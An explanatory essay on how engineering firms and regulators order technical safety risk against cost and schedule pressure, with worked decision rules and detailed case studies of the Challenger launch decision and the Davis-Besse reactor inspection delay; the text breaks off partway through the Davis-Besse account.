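# Safety Culture and the Order of Technical and Commercial Risk in Engineering Firms

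## What it means to put technical risk first

Engineering firms often learn that a product is dangerous when the delivery date is close and most of the money has been spent. Managers then need to find out how likely the fault is to hurt someone and how badly, and what a delay, a redesign or a recall would cost. They can settle the question of harm before they consider cost, discuss both in the same meeting, or start with cost. The sequence they follow is the decision order.

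Technical risk is the chance that a machine, structure or process will fail and hurt people or destroy property, combined with how bad the harm would be. Commercial risk is the chance of losing money, time, contracts or market share. The two overlap, since an accident also brings lawsuits and lost orders, but assessing them requires different evidence. A stress engineer can estimate how soon a part will crack without knowing what the contract is worth.

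Public agencies also face commercial risk in this sense. A space agency or a navy sells nothing, but its managers must meet budgets and launch dates, and they can lose funding or a whole programme if they don't. This pressure affects safety decisions much as pressure from an impatient customer does.

### Safety culture and safety climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals which ensures, "as an overriding priority", that safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance".

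"Overriding priority" here means that safety issues must get scrutiny in proportion to their seriousness, whatever else is pressing. It does not mean that safety wins against cost every time. Elsewhere in the same report, the group wrote that safety overrides production and project schedules "if necessary", and that regulators should set standards while recognising "the inevitable residual risk". So the definition is closer to a rule about the order of decisions than to one about how much a firm must finally spend.

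INSAG expected every operator to reply "But this is what we do already", so it listed signs that an outsider could check. Pay incentives at a plant should not depend on output alone. Managers who delay a restart for safety reasons should discuss the delay with the staff who are worried about it, because staff learn from such decisions whether safety comes before output. Large organisations should have internal safety units that report to senior management.

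In its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It gives production, schedule and cost as examples of those goals and warns that some bonus schemes could work against a safe decision. However, the statement has no legal force. The commission tracks licensees' performance but leaves them to monitor their own values, and one member of the public objected that such a document was "largely inadequate" for setting performance standards.

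Both definitions have lasted. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces the IAEA's 2016 wording, which keeps "overriding priority" and widens the scope from nuclear plants to protection and safety generally. The web page for NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* still carries the 2011 text. But a 2025 executive order, which NRC staff cite in their plans for "culture reform", directs the commission to consider the benefits of nuclear power to economic and national security "in addition to" safety, health and the environment when it licenses plants. This directive applies to the regulator and the 2011 definition mainly to the firms it regulates, so they do not contradict each other outright. Still, a regulator that considers benefits and hazards together decides in a different order from the one it recommends to its licensees.

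Safety climate is the part of safety culture that researchers can measure. They study culture through observation and interviews, and climate through questionnaires about employees' shared perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2018). Zohar and Luria (2005) add in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* that workers judge priorities by what managers do when safety and speed conflict, and give little weight to formal declarations. A supervisor who tells a crew to skip certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind teaches the crew that speed comes first, even if the written policy is safety first.

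Zohar and Luria found that the safety climate of a whole organisation affected how safely people behaved, but entirely through the climate of each work group. They attribute this to supervisors giving praise and criticism daily, while promotions and pay reviews come late and are uncertain. A board can therefore decide to put technical risk first while some crews never see that order in practice. Climate surveys measure how important people think safety is, and a workforce can sincerely think it important when nobody has noticed a flaw in the design.

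### The engineer's duty

Engineers also have a duty that does not depend on their firm's culture. The first canon in the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". This duty outranks the fourth canon, which requires them to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers and clients.

When managers overrule an engineer in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The duty of confidentiality does not apply where the law or the code authorises disclosure. If a client insists on plans that break the applicable engineering standards, the engineer must refuse to sign them, notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

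NSPE's *Professional Responsibility if Appropriate Authority Fails to Act* (2023) concerns how far an engineer's duty extends once the authorities know of a danger. It comes from the society's ethics board, which reviews both real and hypothetical cases. In this one, a city's water commission wanted to save money by switching from distant reservoirs to the local river. Its consultant, "Engineer B", warned that without corrosion treatment the river water would leach lead from old pipes, and that even short exposure was a risk, above all for children. The commission decided to switch first and add the treatment later. Engineer B objected at a public meeting, then by letter, then wrote to the state's environment department. The commission replaced Engineer B's firm, and the state approved the switch, allowing five years for the treatment.

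The board found that Engineer B had done enough, because clear notice to the client and the regulator satisfies the obligation. It considered anything further a personal choice that an engineer makes as a citizen. In its view, an engineer still employed by the firm should make that choice only with the employer's knowledge and agreement, though the board added that it did not mean to restrain whistleblowers. The code thus requires engineers to speak up and to refuse to sign. It does not give them the power to halt a project, and because it binds individuals, it does not set the order in which a company makes decisions.

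### Four rules for weighing safety against cost

A firm that has assessed a hazard honestly still needs a rule for deciding what to do about it. Under strict priority, the firm must reduce every hazard it can, whatever money or time that takes. Under a limit rule, it refuses any risk above a fixed limit whatever the cost, and weighs cost only below that limit. Under gross disproportion, a test from British safety law, it may refuse a safety measure only if the cost far exceeds the benefit. Under plain cost-benefit balancing, it refuses a measure whenever the cost exceeds the benefit.

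An invented example shows where these part company. A firm has 200 machines in service, each with ten years of life left, and an accident to any one of them kills 50 people. The firm values a prevented death at £2 million. (Figures of this kind express what it is worth to lower a small risk for many people. Nobody means them as the price of a particular person.) The expected loss from a hazard is then

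machines × years × yearly accident chance per machine × deaths per accident × £2 million.

Hazard A has a yearly accident chance of 1 in 1,000,000 per machine. Over 2,000 machine-years, that gives an expected 0.002 accidents, 0.1 deaths and £0.2 million, and the fix costs £1 million. Hazard B has a yearly accident chance of 1 in 10,000 per machine, which gives an expected 0.2 accidents, 10 deaths and £20 million, and the fix costs £50 million. Assume that each fix removes its hazard completely, that the limit on accident chance is 1 in 100,000 per machine per year, and that "far exceeds" means more than ten times.

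| Rule | Hazard A: £1m to avoid a £0.2m loss | Hazard B: £50m to avoid a £20m loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Fix | Fix |
| Limit rule | Leave | Fix |
| Gross disproportion | Fix (cost is 5 times the benefit) | Fix (cost is 2.5 times the benefit) |
| Plain cost-benefit | Leave | Leave |

Strict priority and gross disproportion lead to the same decisions here only because the fixes are fairly cheap. If the fix for A cost £3 million, fifteen times the benefit, a firm could refuse it under gross disproportion but not under strict priority. The same would be true of B if its fix cost more than £200 million. But because B lies above the limit, the limit rule would still require the firm to fix the machines or take them out of service, whatever the cost.

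The uncomfortable result is in the bottom right-hand corner, where the firm accepts ten expected deaths because preventing them costs too much. A defender of plain balancing would reply that the fix costs £5 million per death prevented, and that the same money could prevent 25 deaths elsewhere at £2 million each, though there is no guarantee that anyone would spend it that way.

A limit rule also leaves open how hard a firm should try once it is under the limit. American nuclear regulation has long required firms to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to drop that duty, as the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'* reported. The commission's chair, Ho Nieh, said the change was "raising the standard for regulatory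 clarity, not lowering the standard for safety". The limits would remain, but the rules would no longer cover a hazard like A.

In practice many firms probably use something looser than any of the four. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Methods of Safety Decision Making* (2011), organisations usually look for a satisfactory option rather than the best one. The article sums up the usual constraint on safety choices as "Good enough, but as cheap as possible". This resembles a limit rule, except that someone inside the firm may be choosing the limit.

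### Why the estimate should come before the price

Three of the four rules depend on the chance of an accident, and estimates of that chance are uncertain when accidents are rare. For hazard B, gross disproportion requires the firm to pay £50 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. If an analyst lowers the estimate to just under a quarter of that, the cost exceeds ten times the benefit and the firm may refuse. Under the limit rule, the estimate would have to fall to a tenth before the firm could refuse. Neither is a large change for an event that nobody has yet observed.

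Experience would probably not expose the error either, because an accident-free record is likely under both estimates. The 200 machines have about an 82 per cent chance of finishing their ten years without an accident if the risk is 1 in 10,000, and a 98 per cent chance if it is 1 in 100,000.

The main reason for assessing the hazard first is that knowing the cost of a fix can bias the estimate. Once people know that the fix costs £50 million, they also know which estimate would make it unnecessary. Without lying, an analyst can choose the milder of two defensible assumptions, or ask for more tests when the result is bad and stop testing when it is good. If the engineers write down their estimate and their reasons before anyone mentions the price, a later change is at least visible, and somebody has to explain it.

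The ILO Encyclopaedia sets out a sequence of safety decisions, proposed by Andrew Hale and colleagues in 1994, that fits this reasoning. Managers first ask what level of safety is acceptable, then what criteria to judge it by, what the current level is and what explains the gap. They choose a remedy only at the fifth step. Real firms cannot separate the steps this neatly, since an experienced engineer usually has a fair idea of what a redesign costs. Firms can more realistically keep that cost out of the discussion than out of people's thinking.

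The burden of proof also settles soft cases. It determines whether people must show that the system is safe before going ahead or that it is unsafe before stopping. In the water case, the commission's replacement consultants reported that there was "insufficient information" to predict how severe any health risk might be, and the switch went ahead. If the commission had been required to show that the river water was safe, the same finding would have stopped the switch.

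The invented machines show how much can depend on who has the burden of proof. The firm would need about 300,000 machine-years of accident-free service, or 1,500 years for 200 machines, to show from service alone that the yearly chance is below 1 in 100,000 with the usual 95 per cent confidence. A critic who wanted to prove hazard B from accidents would wait an average of 50 years for the first one. Tests and analysis can shorten both periods, but when the evidence is thin, whoever has the burden tends to lose. If it falls on those who want to go ahead, some safe products will arrive late or never.

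### Drift towards the edge

The hazards so far have been events that a meeting could deal with. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, thought that most of the danger builds up between such meetings. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes a workplace as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Management pushes work away from economic failure, and staff look for the way that takes least effort. People also vary how they do a job from day to day, and under these two steady pressures the variations add up to a drift towards the safety boundary.

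Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, so a lapse in one can go unnoticed because it has no visible effect, and each person's safety margin depends on what others have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure had each made choices that seemed sensible within their own area, but together these choices meant that one ordinary slip could sink the ship. In a related process, the normalisation of deviance, people do see warning signs but come to accept them because nothing bad has followed yet.

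In *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, Marais (2005) explains that the pressures are so lopsided partly because organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term. A manager sees this quarter's saving immediately but may never see that the safety margin is thinner.

People can use up a safety margin without ever deciding to. Helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport, for example, used to hold at a spot named Hains Point. In a talk reported in AIN's *Margin Is Aviation's Missing Safety Metric, Safety Expert Tells Standdown* (2026), the human factors professor Ivan Pupulidy said that the hold shrank to a brief delay and then disappeared under pressure for efficiency, without anyone breaking a rule. An army helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport in January 2025. Pupulidy did not claim that the missing hold explains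 the collision, and he rejects simple cause-and-effect accounts of such systems.

Rasmussen doubted two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and a campaign counters cost pressure only for as long as someone sustains it. Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundary explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it. He suggested that this could also raise efficiency, since working close to a known boundary may be safer than working behind a large margin that shrinks unnoticed.

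The model is a diagram without units, and it draws heavily on accident reports, which leave out the firms that drifted for years and came to no harm. It therefore cannot be used to measure how fast a given firm is drifting. It matters to the argument about order because it describes how a firm can assess the hazard first at every formal review and still be working from an assessment that daily practice has made obsolete.

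### The case against strict priority

Assessing hazards first may be sensible, but the strongest objection to letting safety settle every decision is that no activity is free of risk. Engineers can nearly always make a machine a little safer by adding another test or backup, or by taking another month, so a firm that gave safety strict priority in every decision would never ship anything. INSAG concedes this in its phrase about residual risk.

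The other half of the objection is that money is limited. Suppose the firm with the 200 machines has only £50 million. Fixing B uses all of it and prevents ten expected deaths. Fixing A first prevents a tenth of an expected death and leaves the firm £1 million short of fixing B. Strict priority requires both fixes but does not help the firm choose between them, because choosing requires comparing costs, which the rule forbids. A society faces a similar choice, since it could spend the same money on hospitals or road crossings.

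Defenders of strict priority can fairly reply that the second half of the objection assumes money saved on one hazard goes to another. In a firm, that money may well go to shareholders or to meeting the schedule. The objection is strong where a safety budget really is fixed, but where it is not, "we could save more lives elsewhere" can be an excuse for saving none. The reply does not answer the first half of the objection, so strict priority still fails as a literal rule.

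A firm that assesses the hazard before it looks at the price can still apply any of the other three rules, including plain cost-benefit balancing, which needs an honest accident estimate as much as the others do. The drawback is that, close to a deadline, the assessment often causes the delay, and somebody has to decide how long the engineers may take and whether the machines keep running in the meantime.

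## Challenger, 1986: engineers are asked to prove a launch unsafe

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because the weather was too cold for the boosters' rubber seals. Thiokol's managers reversed that advice the same night. Most of what outsiders know about the reversal comes from testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman.

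### The joint and its seals

The Commission traced the accident to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster. Thiokol built each booster as a set of steel cylinders filled with solid fuel, which crews joined end to end. The rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, ran round the joint to hold in the burning gas, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. The designers expected the gas pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap between the steel walls and seal it. If the primary ring failed, the backup ring was meant to do the same.

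In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a lit motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the walls bent apart and the gap opened. Later tests confirmed that the backup ring could lose contact with the steel, so it might not work when the primary ring failed. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Marshall's engineers repeated the objection in memos in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to them.

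Cold makes the problem worse because it leaves the rubber stiff and slow to spring back, and the rings must seal within a fraction of a second, while the walls are still moving. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, compared sealing with cold rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-ring material between plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that the backup ring had only a slight chance of sealing if it was needed more than a third of a second after ignition.

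### How the damage became acceptable

Crews recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, and engineers took them apart. After the second flight, in November 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings, yet the damage was not reported at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring was unreliable and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. The joint did not meet the programme's rule that such systems must survive a single failure, so headquarters signed a waiver.

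When erosion appeared again in February 1984, engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5 per cent. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas blew past the primary rings in two of the joints between segments and blackened the grease behind them, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol's 18-page analysis reached the top-level review as a single chart that did not mention temperature.

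In April 1985 a primary ring in a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the motor, never sealed. Gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and began to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which is meant to stop flights until somebody resolves a problem or justifies flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the seal problems as closed, although no fix existed. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

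The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these flights in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and coined the term "normalisation of deviance". Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and concluded that the joint could stand it. They then treated that much damage as expected and compared the next flight with it instead of with the original design. The booster project stopped classing erosion as an anomaly, so it dropped out of the tracking system.

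The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, attacked the reasoning behind one such margin. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in tests. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was never meant to crack.

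### The teleconference of 27 January

NASA called off a launch on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, and insisted that engineers, not programme managers, make the decision.

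The main call began at about 8.45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Utah, Marshall and the launch site. Boisjoly explained how the cold would slow the O-rings. He was asked to quantify the danger but had no data to do so. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a seal at 75°F, and Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F had been much worse. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

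George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, called the advice appalling. Mulloy argued that the data did not change NASA's reasons for flying and asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April, though witnesses remember his words differently. He later explained that there was no launch rule for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights. His objection to the 53°F limit was reasonable, because a rule against launching below the coldest previous temperature would also have stopped the 53°F flight, when the record was 57°F. The engineers could have answered that the 53°F flight was the one that had alarmed them.

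Hardy added that NASA should not launch against its contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, would not recommend launching over the engineers' objections. At that point the company had backed its engineers' assessment of the hazard, and the launch was effectively off.

Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, which became about thirty. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president in Utah, told the group they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again on a notepad, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch.

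At about 11 o'clock Kilminster read out the Thiokol managers' reasons for launching. They said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion so far, and that the backup would seal if the primary did not. The managers were relying on a backup ring that NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody on the line spoke. McDonald kept arguing with NASA's managers in Florida and said that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle managers all testified that they never heard of Thiokol's objection. When Challenger lifted off, the joint was at about 31°F (−1°C).

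Lund's explanation for changing position matters more here than the remark about hats. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not. Boisjoly described the same change, and Feynman pointed out at the hearing that proof was impossible because the seals had not failed on earlier flights. As in the water case, the outcome depended on the burden of proof, since the same inconclusive data would have stopped the launch under the usual one.

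The burden of proof could shift without anyone ordering it. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy thought the discussion was much like earlier ones, and Mason said Hardy's "appalled" remark made little difference. All three may have been sincere. A supplier whose customer keeps asking for proof of danger can start looking for it without noticing that the customer used to ask for proof of safety.

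### What the schedule and the contract did

NASA originally planned up to 60 shuttle launches a year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and had cut the figure to 24 before the accident. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, which the Commission doubted it could have managed. Of the roughly 300 parts Challenger needed, technicians had taken 45 from other shuttles. The review for its flight took place while the previous mission was still in orbit. That mission, launched at 58°F, returned with new O-ring damage too late for the review to consider it. The Commission wrote that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". In a separate inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology disagreed with some of the Commission's findings but also found that the drive for 24 flights a year had created pressure.

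Thiokol had won the booster contract, worth an estimated $800 million, in 1973. NASA's evaluators ranked it last of four bidders on design and development, but its bid was the cheapest. The selection officials decided that its technical weaknesses were "readily correctable" and that fixing them would not cancel the saving. Cost therefore had a strong influence on the boosters before anyone had tested the joint, more than a decade before the teleconference.

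The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". This is plausible, because they changed their minds straight after the customer objected. But nobody mentions the contract in the testimony the Commission printed about the private discussion. Mason said that the managers had gone back over the evidence and given more weight to tests in which badly cut rings still sealed. The contract could also have been a reason for caution, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem.

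The evidence for schedule pressure inside the meeting is more direct, because Mulloy's remark about April was about how a temperature limit would affect the schedule, and he made it while the engineers were still arguing about the hazard. Waiting for better weather might have meant only a short delay, since Thiokol's people thought in the first call that day that noon or the afternoon would be late enough. A standing limit of 53°F would have ruled out many more launch days, and Mulloy objected to that. The Commission investigated possible pressure from outside NASA, including rumours about the president's State of the Union address, and found none.

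### A broken process or a normal one

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It criticised Marshall's managers for keeping serious problems to themselves, and thought it highly unlikely that the officials above them would have launched if they had known all the facts. Vaughan, by contrast, found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that years of accepted damage had made the risk look ordinary. According to the summary of her argument in *Engineering Disasters* (Gapinski, 2019), a review of such failures, conformity was at the root of the accident. Many of the managers were former engineers, and Vaughan thought their new role had changed how they saw risk.

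Much of the Commission's evidence fits Vaughan's account. The readiness reviews took place in the prescribed order, and Mulloy testified that the launch broke no launch rule and needed no waiver because of the cold. Even McDonald, who argued against launching, had seven weeks earlier signed the letter asking NASA to close the seal problem. But the managers did not follow every rule. NASA required them to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that officials at that level did not know of this one.

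If the trouble was poor communication, NASA needed better reporting, but if it was normalisation, better reporting would not have been enough, because senior officials might have judged the news by the same relaxed standards. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of seal erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The flights continued, although the Commission thought the history in that briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next launch. Vaughan's account therefore explains the long record of erosion better. It works less well for the final night, when the engineers did see the cold as abnormal and said so, and only a change in the burden of proof overcame their objections.

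### Would better charts have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. None of their charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Tufte drew that plot, which also showed that the forecast temperature was far below that of any earlier launch. He thought nobody who saw it would have risked flying.

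The Commission had already made a similar point. The managers compared only the flights that had suffered damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. With the undamaged flights included, there was one. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. (The count covers only the joints between segments, and the boosters from one of the 20 were lost at sea.)

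Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and two colleagues replied to Tufte in 2002. They said that the engineers did not have temperatures that evening for all the earlier flights, and that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. They also objected that his damage score combined different kinds of damage, when the engineers were worried about gas blowing past a ring that was slow to seal. This had happened in the joints between segments on only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F, so a plot of those two points would have supported Mulloy's position as much as Boisjoly's.

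From February 1984, technicians checked these joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which blew holes in the putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after this change, so the leak check, rather than the cold, might explain their damage. But among the 15 flights from then until Challenger's, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the six damaged ones would be about 1 in 90. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the results.

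NASA and Thiokol could have found this pattern before January 1986, but neither looked for it. It would probably have strengthened the engineers' case, though it is less likely to have settled the matter that night. Tufte's chart shows damage, and every damaged flight had returned safely, so managers who wanted proof that the joint would fail could still have found none in the chart.

### Who made the estimate

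Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. At 24 flights a year, NASA would lose a shuttle about every four years by the engineers' figure and about every 4,000 years by the managers'. Anyone who believes the managers' figure will find it hard to justify even a short delay for safety, and so can decide to launch before anyone mentions the schedule.

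The 24 flights without a loss before Challenger could not show who was right, since even on the engineers' figure NASA had a 79 per cent chance of such a record. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68.

Feynman found that engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. For the shuttle's main engines, which Thiokol did not make, the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, NASA's management at 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The consultant, who had the least to lose from a high figure, gave the highest one. Four estimates are too few to prove a rule, but they are a reason to consider an estimator's employer as well as their training.

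NASA defended its optimism by arguing that, because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be. He thought the managers might have been trying to protect NASA's funding, or might really have believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

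### What one launch can prove

Before the Challenger accident, 24 shuttle flights used the same faulty joint, and all of them returned. Anyone who judged the launch decisions by their results in December 1985 would have called them successful. Experiments have since found that people read near misses as evidence of safety. The accident exposed weaknesses that the earlier decisions already had.

Hardy said during the call that NASA should not launch against Thiokol's advice, so if the company had kept to its first recommendation, Challenger would almost certainly have stayed on the ground that morning. Thiokol changed its recommendation without any new test or measurement. But a delay would not have repaired the joint, and the next crew would have flown with it too, perhaps on a day just warm enough for the seals to hold.

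It is much harder to say how often managers are right to overrule engineers. Investigators examined this call closely because seven people died the next day, but they had no such reason to examine calls before flights that ended well. An ethics study by Pinkus and colleagues (1997), which Gapinski cites, found that NASA's leaders often heard engineers oppose a launch and warn of catastrophe. Most of those shuttles landed safely. Some of the warnings may have been mistaken, and others may have been right about a danger that did not cause an accident on that flight. A manager cannot tell from Challenger alone how much weight the next warning deserves.

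## Davis-Besse, 2001–2002: a regulator weighs the cost of a shutdown

In November 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year. Eight days after the draft reached the commissioners, the NRC dropped it and accepted a later shutdown date that the owner had offered. Thiokol's managers had a customer to please when they reversed their advice, but the NRC sells nothing and can order a power station to shut down, so it should find it easier to judge a hazard before considering the cost.

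### Cracked nozzles and boric acid

A reactor of this type keeps its cooling water under high pressure in a steel vessel with a bolted lid. At Davis-Besse the lid was more than six inches (about 17 cm) thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through it, and most of them guided the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps to control the reaction but corrodes carbon steel. A thin stainless steel lining protects the inside of the lid, but the outside is unlined, so water that leaks through can corrode it.

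Nozzles can crack in two directions. A crack along the tube causes a leak, which engineers expected plant staff to notice long before it became dangerous. A crack around the tube can sever it, and the pressure could then force the nozzle out of the lid. Water would escape through the hole, and if the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel could melt.

In early 2001 operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks of this second kind. That August the NRC asked the owners of all 69 American reactors of the type how they knew that their nozzles were sound. It wanted the 12 most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Staff chose the date because inspection equipment was scarce and owners needed time to plan a shutdown. They told the NRC's Inspector General that the date had no technical basis (*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*,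 2002).

By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an agreed date. Its owner, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. But cracks had been found in all six of the other working reactors built by the same manufacturer, including cracks around the nozzles in three. FENOC sent photographs of its lid from earlier shutdowns, but NRC staff thought they were too poor to justify an exception.

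### From an order to an agreed date

On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office wrote that public safety "cannot be assured" without the inspections, and that running the plant beyond December without them was "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers did not object to the draft order, which went to the commissioners on 21 November.

The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December and unsafe a few days later. Staff had no good answer, because they had picked the date for convenience. The question was reasonable, but the case for the order was that nobody had inspected the nozzles, which didn't depend on the date. The Inspector General found that staff became so preoccupied with defending the deadline that they lost sight of their own finding about safety.

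On about 27 November a senior NRC manager told FENOC's president about the draft and asked what the company could offer instead. That afternoon FENOC offered to shut down by 16 February, the earliest it could get new fuel. It also offered to lower the water temperature from 605°F to 598°F (318°C to 314°C) to slow the cracking, do less maintenance on the backup systems so that more of them stayed available, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling.

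The next day 12 to 16 NRC staff discussed the offer for several hours and voted twice. First they chose between the offer and the order, and three people chose the order. Then they voted on whether a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed it was not. The three dissenters told the director they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent, and on 29 November the director dropped the order.

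The two votes placed the burden of proof differently. Under the draft order, FENOC had to show that its nozzles were sound. In the second vote, the reactor could run unless somebody thought an accident was likely within the next eleven weeks. An engineer can doubt that a reactor is safe and still think an accident in that time improbable, since most reactors with a serious fault do not fail in any given eleven weeks.

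### The hole in the lid

FENOC shut the reactor on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five nozzles, according to the Inspector General, though GAO counts three cracked nozzles. The only crack that ran around a nozzle was 1.18 inches (3 cm) long and did not go through the wall, which was less severe than NRC staff had allowed for.

In early March, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity in the lid beside it, about 5 inches (13 cm) long and nearly as wide. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel and left only the stainless steel lining, which was between 3/16 and 3/8 of an inch (5 to 10 mm) thick, according to official documents. The designers never meant the lining to hold the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the US Energy Department, attributes the discovery to chance.

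The NRC estimated in 2004 that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed. FENOC's original shutdown date of 30 March was only a few weeks before the earliest estimated failure. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, so the 47 extra days that the NRC allowed probably added little to it, but they prolonged the time in which only a thin lining held in the reactor's water.

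### The Inspector General and the chairman

The Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay in large part because they wanted to limit what an early shutdown would cost FENOC. Company managers had told NRC officials the cost of an extra shutdown, and staff said they had taken it into account. They were also following an NRC performance goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden". Some of their reasons were not only financial. One engineer thought the country had only two sets of the inspection equipment, in which case the plant might have stood idle for weeks waiting for one. FENOC had also warned about the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio.

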